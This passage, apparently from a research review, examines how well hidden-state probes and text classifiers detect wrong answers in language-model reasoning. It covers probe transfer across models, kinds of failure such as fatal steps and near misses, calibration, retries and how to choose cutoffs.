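angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

where u is the vector for the new trace and v is the vector for an anchor. Each trace becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A new model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label any of its answers.

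The team tested whether probes transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes predicted from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a MATH problem would be right. An anchored probe had an average AUROC of 0.818 on the model that supplied its training data and 0.752 on the others. Choosing the probe that had transferred best among the remaining models raised the average on new models to 0.780, about the same as an ordinary probe trained on the new model (0.779). When the model changed and the benchmark also changed from MATH to GSM8K, the AUROC was still 0.705.

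The transferred probe then failed on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe trained on that model's own solutions reached about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probe didn't detect it. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the cause may be the model's design, which sends each token through only some of its components.

The probe may transfer between models because it is again detecting how difficult the problem is. After 128 tokens the model has barely started, and in Zhou and colleagues' traces, certainty that early reflected only difficulty. If four models of similar ability struggle with the same problems, a probe that detects hard problems would work on all of them. A classifier that uses only the wording of the question would help to settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

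#### Moving the text instead

A probe can also stay on its original model, which then reads the new model's output. LiLaVe performed almost as well this way when Llama read answers by Phi-3.5-mini, and the probes in *Grounding Probes* are designed to work like this. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) uses an outside model to convert passages of the trace into embeddings, then measures how close the reasoning comes to each option of a multiple-choice question. The answering model reasons without access to the options. This method requires the text of the answering model's reasoning but not its hidden states.

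### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Azizian and colleagues used none above 8 billion, and Davidov and colleagues used none above 7 billion. Even in Kazei's November 2026 study, the largest model had 4 billion.

Bakker and Louizos moved a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the probe's AUROC was 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Moving a probe from the larger model to the smaller one gave results near chance. However, the probe predicted which option was correct rather than whether the model's own answer was correct. Ying and colleagues' main model also had 70 billion parameters, but they worked mainly with statements supplied to the model. Neither study shows how well a classifier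 can judge a large model's reasoning about a hard problem.

A probe needs a model's hidden states while it runs, and a text classifier needs the complete reasoning trace, but many developers of closed models withhold the hidden states and show only a summary of the reasoning or the final response. Outside researchers can still study the final answers or sample several of them, but they can't check whether a probe that works on an 8-billion-parameter model would also work on a leading commercial one.

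Developers can run probes on their own models, and Bakker and Louizos cite Google's work on Gemini as an example of probes already used to detect misuse. Anchored probes might allow some outside testing, because researchers could train one on open models and give it to a developer to run privately. Given the failure on GPT-OSS-20B, the developer would still have to check the probe against labelled answers from its own model.

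## Which wrong answers do they miss?

Even on familiar problems, a classifier can miss some kinds of wrong answers much more often than others, and it tends to miss errors from which the model is unlikely to recover. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence. At a cutoff of 0.5, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model classified as correct 81% of the wrong answers in which one step had left the model unable to reach the right answer, compared with 47% of those in which the model could still have recovered.

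### Restarting failed traces

You can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the problem was too hard for the model, one step ruined a promising attempt, or the model was unlucky. To find out, Subhnil and colleagues divided each wrong trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and had the model start again from many points along it. The share of restarts from each point that succeed shows whether the model could still have reached a right answer from there.

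Here is an invented trace with ten steps and eight restarts from each point.

| Restarted after step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The last row gives the highest success rate at each point or any later one. The team treats a trace as unrecoverable once this rate falls to 0.1 or below, which first happens here after step 8. The fatal step is therefore step 7 or 8. The zero after step 4 doesn't mean the trace was unrecoverable by then, because some restarts after step 6 succeeded.

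If every restart had failed, the paper would call the problem a capability gap, meaning it was beyond the model. If two of the eight restarts after step 10 had succeeded, the trace would be a near miss, because the model could still have reached the right answer from the end of its reasoning. When a trace has a fatal step, the model can often still reach the right answer by starting over, but not by continuing from where the trace ended.

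The team applied this to two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which each made about four attempts at each of 35,854 hard maths problems. The larger model got 17% of its 144,000 attempts wrong. By the paper's counts, about 53% of these wrong attempts were beyond the model, 38% had a fatal step and 9% were near misses.

Other researchers divide failures in similar ways. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts traces from just before they go wrong, and some then reach the right answer while others keep failing. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses token-level uncertainty to separate traces that commit early to a wrong path from those in which uncertainty keeps building until the end.

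### How well the probe detects errors overall

The probe is a small transformer, with about 17 million parameters for the 8B model. It reads the hidden states of two layers at each step, and its only training label was whether the final answer was right. Subhnil and colleagues compared it with classifiers that use eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the answer appears, and how long the sentences are. The table gives AUROCs on new problems.

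| Classifier | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gradient boosting on text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The probe's AUROC is about 0.035 higher than gradient boosting's for both models. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is below the 0.05 that the team had decided in advance to require as evidence that the probe uses information in the hidden states. Adding the text features to the probe's score raised the AUROC by less than 0.005, so the probe already captures nearly everything useful in those features.

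*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger gap, 0.20, between hidden states and surface features of the text. The gap may be larger partly because of the strength of the text classifier. For the 8B model here, the probe's lead would have been about twice as large if the team had tried only logistic regression as the text classifier.

Part of the probe's AUROC also comes from properties of the problem and the length of the trace. After the team removed the influence of trace length, difficulty and three other variables, the AUROC fell to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one.

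### Why a calibrated probe can miss most errors

The probe was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model. It still accepted most of the wrong answers at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Kind of failure | Accepted, 4B model | Accepted, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

For the 8B model, this is about 78% of all wrong answers. A classifier can be well calibrated and still miss this many because wrong answers are a minority. Suppose it gives 950 of 1,000 answers a score of 0.86 and the other 50 a score of 0.26. If it is well calibrated, about 133 of the 950 answers and 37 of the 50 are wrong, so the higher-scoring group contains about 78% of the wrong answers.

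| | Scored 0.86 | Scored 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 817 | 13 |
| Wrong: beyond the model | 73 | 17 |
| Wrong: fatal step | 53 | 12 |
| Wrong: near miss | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 950 | 50 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since 86% of the first group and 26% of the second are right. But 133 of the 170 wrong answers are in the first group, and a cutoff of 0.5 accepts all 133. Calibration limits how many wrong answers can get each score, but not what kind they are. The classifier would still be perfectly calibrated if all 65 answers with a fatal step were in the first group and 12 other wrong answers moved to the second.

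The errors a probe catches are also a biased sample. Near misses were 9% of the 8B model's wrong answers but about 21% of the wrong answers the probe rejected. Someone who looked only at the rejected answers would therefore overestimate the share of the model's errors that are easy to fix.

Other differences between the traces account for most of the probe's greater success with near misses. For the 8B model, the probe missed fatal-step errors 35 percentage points more often than near misses. Adjusting for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best success rate from the start reduced the gap to 12.5 points. For the 4B model, the same adjustment reduced it from 22 points to 3.7, below the 8 points that the team had set as the smallest effect worth counting.

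### What changes with different training

A second probe used the same hidden states, but for wrong traces it learned to predict the success rate of restarts from each point. The first probe had learned to score every step of a wrong trace 0. The change reversed which kind of wrong trace usually scored higher. For the 8B model, the first probe scored a fatal-step trace above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time.

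The reversal makes sense, because near misses by definition have a higher success rate at the end. But the two probes also differed in other parts of their design and training, so the new target may not be the only cause. The second probe's overall AUROC was about 0.025 lower. The paper reports only how the second probe ranks the two kinds of failure, so at a given cutoff the probe may not catch more fatal-step errors and might just accept more near misses.

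Hidden states were much less useful for finding where a trace went wrong. Fatal steps tend to come late, so the team compared its probes with a rule that always points to the same fraction of the way through:

t = round(f × (L − 1))

Here L is the number of steps, and the team chose f using other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, the rule picks step 15. For the 4B model, the rule's pick was within two steps of the fatal step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find that step scored 46.3% and did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

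Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only with one of two training settings. The hidden states may therefore contain a little information about the location. Some probes are fairly good at recognising a single incorrect step, but that is a different task because a model can recover from an incorrect step.

### How far to trust the three categories

The labels are noisy because most points had only eight restarts. If the true chance of success is 20%, eight independent restarts will all fail about 17% of the time. Some of the 4B model's traces also had a separate set of restarts. Of the 815 traces with a fatal step according to that set, 84 fell in a different category according to the main set.

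The model may be able to solve some problems in the "beyond the model" group. The original attempts could use about 16,000 tokens, but each restart could use only 4,096, so a problem that needs long reasoning could look impossible. The group also includes right answers that the grader marked wrong. Correcting the known grading errors lowered the probe's miss rate in this group only from 80% to 78%.

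A mistake in recording the hidden states may have weakened the probes. The program read each state somewhat too early, and for about half the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The team did not repeat the tests with corrected positions, so the failure to find the fatal step is less conclusive than it seems from the number of training runs. All the results come from one family of models and hard maths problems, so the miss rates may be quite different for other models or problems.

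### Errors that look like right answers

Classifiers based on the text can similarly miss wrong solutions whose arithmetic is correct. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, trained one on the wording of GSM8K solutions by Llama 2 7B and on checks of their arithmetic. Its AUROC was 0.741, but about two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Llama calculated 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each equation is true, but the problem gives no reason to multiply 16 by 3. The classifier accepted the solution, although the right answer is $18.

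The classifier flagged only 12% of the errors in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan. It flagged 18.3% of right answers, so on these errors it did worse than flagging at random.

Hegde also tried a program that changes a number in the question, repeats the trace's calculations with the new number, and compares the result with the model's answer to the changed question. This check doesn't rely on visible mistakes. With 32 eggs, the calculations above give $178, but the model answered $72. The check rejected 81% of solutions with a wrong plan or a misread question, but it also rejected 46% of right answers. It misses a wrong answer when the model applies the same wrong method to both questions.

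Probes on factual questions also do worse on errors that the model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples from those that varied. On science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.92 for the varying errors and 0.79 for the repeated ones. The AUROC for a measure of agreement between samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, as expected for a method that uses consistency as a sign of correctness.

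A second model can help here, because models often differ in which errors they repeat. When Tan and colleagues combined the original probe with one on another model that read the same answer, the AUROC for repeated errors on those science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model was larger, which may account for some of the gain. But in a test with Qwen2.5-7B, adding a smaller model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, also raised the AUROC, from 0.825 to 0.845.

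Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest why some factual errors are hard to detect. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and it recalls true facts about him through much the same internal process. Their best probe on Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.69 for errors of this kind and 0.93 for errors that didn't depend on such an association. They recommend reporting the two separately. An average would depend heavily on the mix of errors, and errors from strong associations were more common for well-known subjects.

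### What another attempt can fix

Once an answer is known to be wrong, the pattern of token probabilities can help predict whether a retry will work. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,423 cases in which small models had failed a maths, code or science problem at least once in ten attempts. It compared simple retries with raising the temperature at one point in the trace, and with mixing in the predictions of an earlier version of the model.

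Mixing the current model's raw scores with an earlier version's can change which token is most probable, which raising the temperature never does. For example, if the current model scores a wrong token 5 and the right one 4, and the earlier version scores them 1 and 4, a 70:30 mixture scores them 3.8 and 4.0, which puts the right token ahead.

By the team's criteria, retrying was enough in 43% of cases, and no method they tried worked in 20%. In the other 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and another method beat it by at least five percentage points. These groups don't match those of Subhnil and colleagues, because retrying from the beginning can fix both near misses and traces with a fatal step.

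Islah and colleagues then chose a method without any training, using three features. The features measure how widely the current model's probabilities depart from the earlier version's, how concentrated the departures are, and how easily a change in temperature would shift the probabilities at the largest departure. Overall, this succeeded 37.3% of the time, no better than retrying (37.2%). Compared with retrying, it gained 12.2 points in the 37% of cases where another method was better, but lost 7.2 points in the rest.

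The 12.2-point gain is weak evidence of a practical benefit, because the team could identify those cases only after trying all the methods. But the features do contain some information about which failures can be fixed. When the team used them to sort failures into groups, retrying corrected 40% of one group and 65% of another. Unlike a probe that judges a single trace, this method needs attempts already known to be wrong and the probabilities from two versions of the model.

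### Choosing a cutoff

The best cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a person can check an answer at cost c and correct it if necessary, while accepting a wrong answer costs L. With a calibrated score p, checking is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is greater than c, or

p < 1 − c/L

A cutoff of 0.5 is therefore right only if a wrong answer costs twice as much as a check. If a check costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $10, the cutoff should be 0.9. In the example with 1,000 answers, a cutoff of 0.9 means checking all of them, which costs $1,000. A cutoff of 0.5 would cost $1,380, with $50 for checks and $1,330 for the 133 wrong answers it accepts.

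The calculation changes if the response to a low score is a retry, which can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If retries fix a share R of the wrong answers and spoil a share D of the right ones, Hegde shows that they help only when the share of flagged answers that are wrong is greater than

D / (R + D)

In Hegde's test, retrying fixed 12.3% of the flagged answers that were wrong (R) and spoiled 74.6% of those that were right (D), so at least 86% of flagged answers had to be wrong for retrying to produce a net gain. The actual figure was 87.6%, and retrying 540 answers fixed 58 and spoiled 50, a net gain of eight. A classifier that flagged 540 wrong answers and no right ones would have gained only about 66, if retries had still fixed the same share. Llama 2 7B solved only 28% of the problems before any retries, so a current model would probably fix a much larger share of wrong answers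 and spoil a much smaller share of right ones.

R also depends on which failures the classifier catches. A retry can fix many near misses, but a problem the model can't solve needs a person or a stronger model. Anyone setting a cutoff should therefore restart a sample of wrong answers from a labelled test set, sort them by kind of failure, and count how many of each kind pass the cutoff. The restarts take dozens of extra generations per trace, but only during testing.
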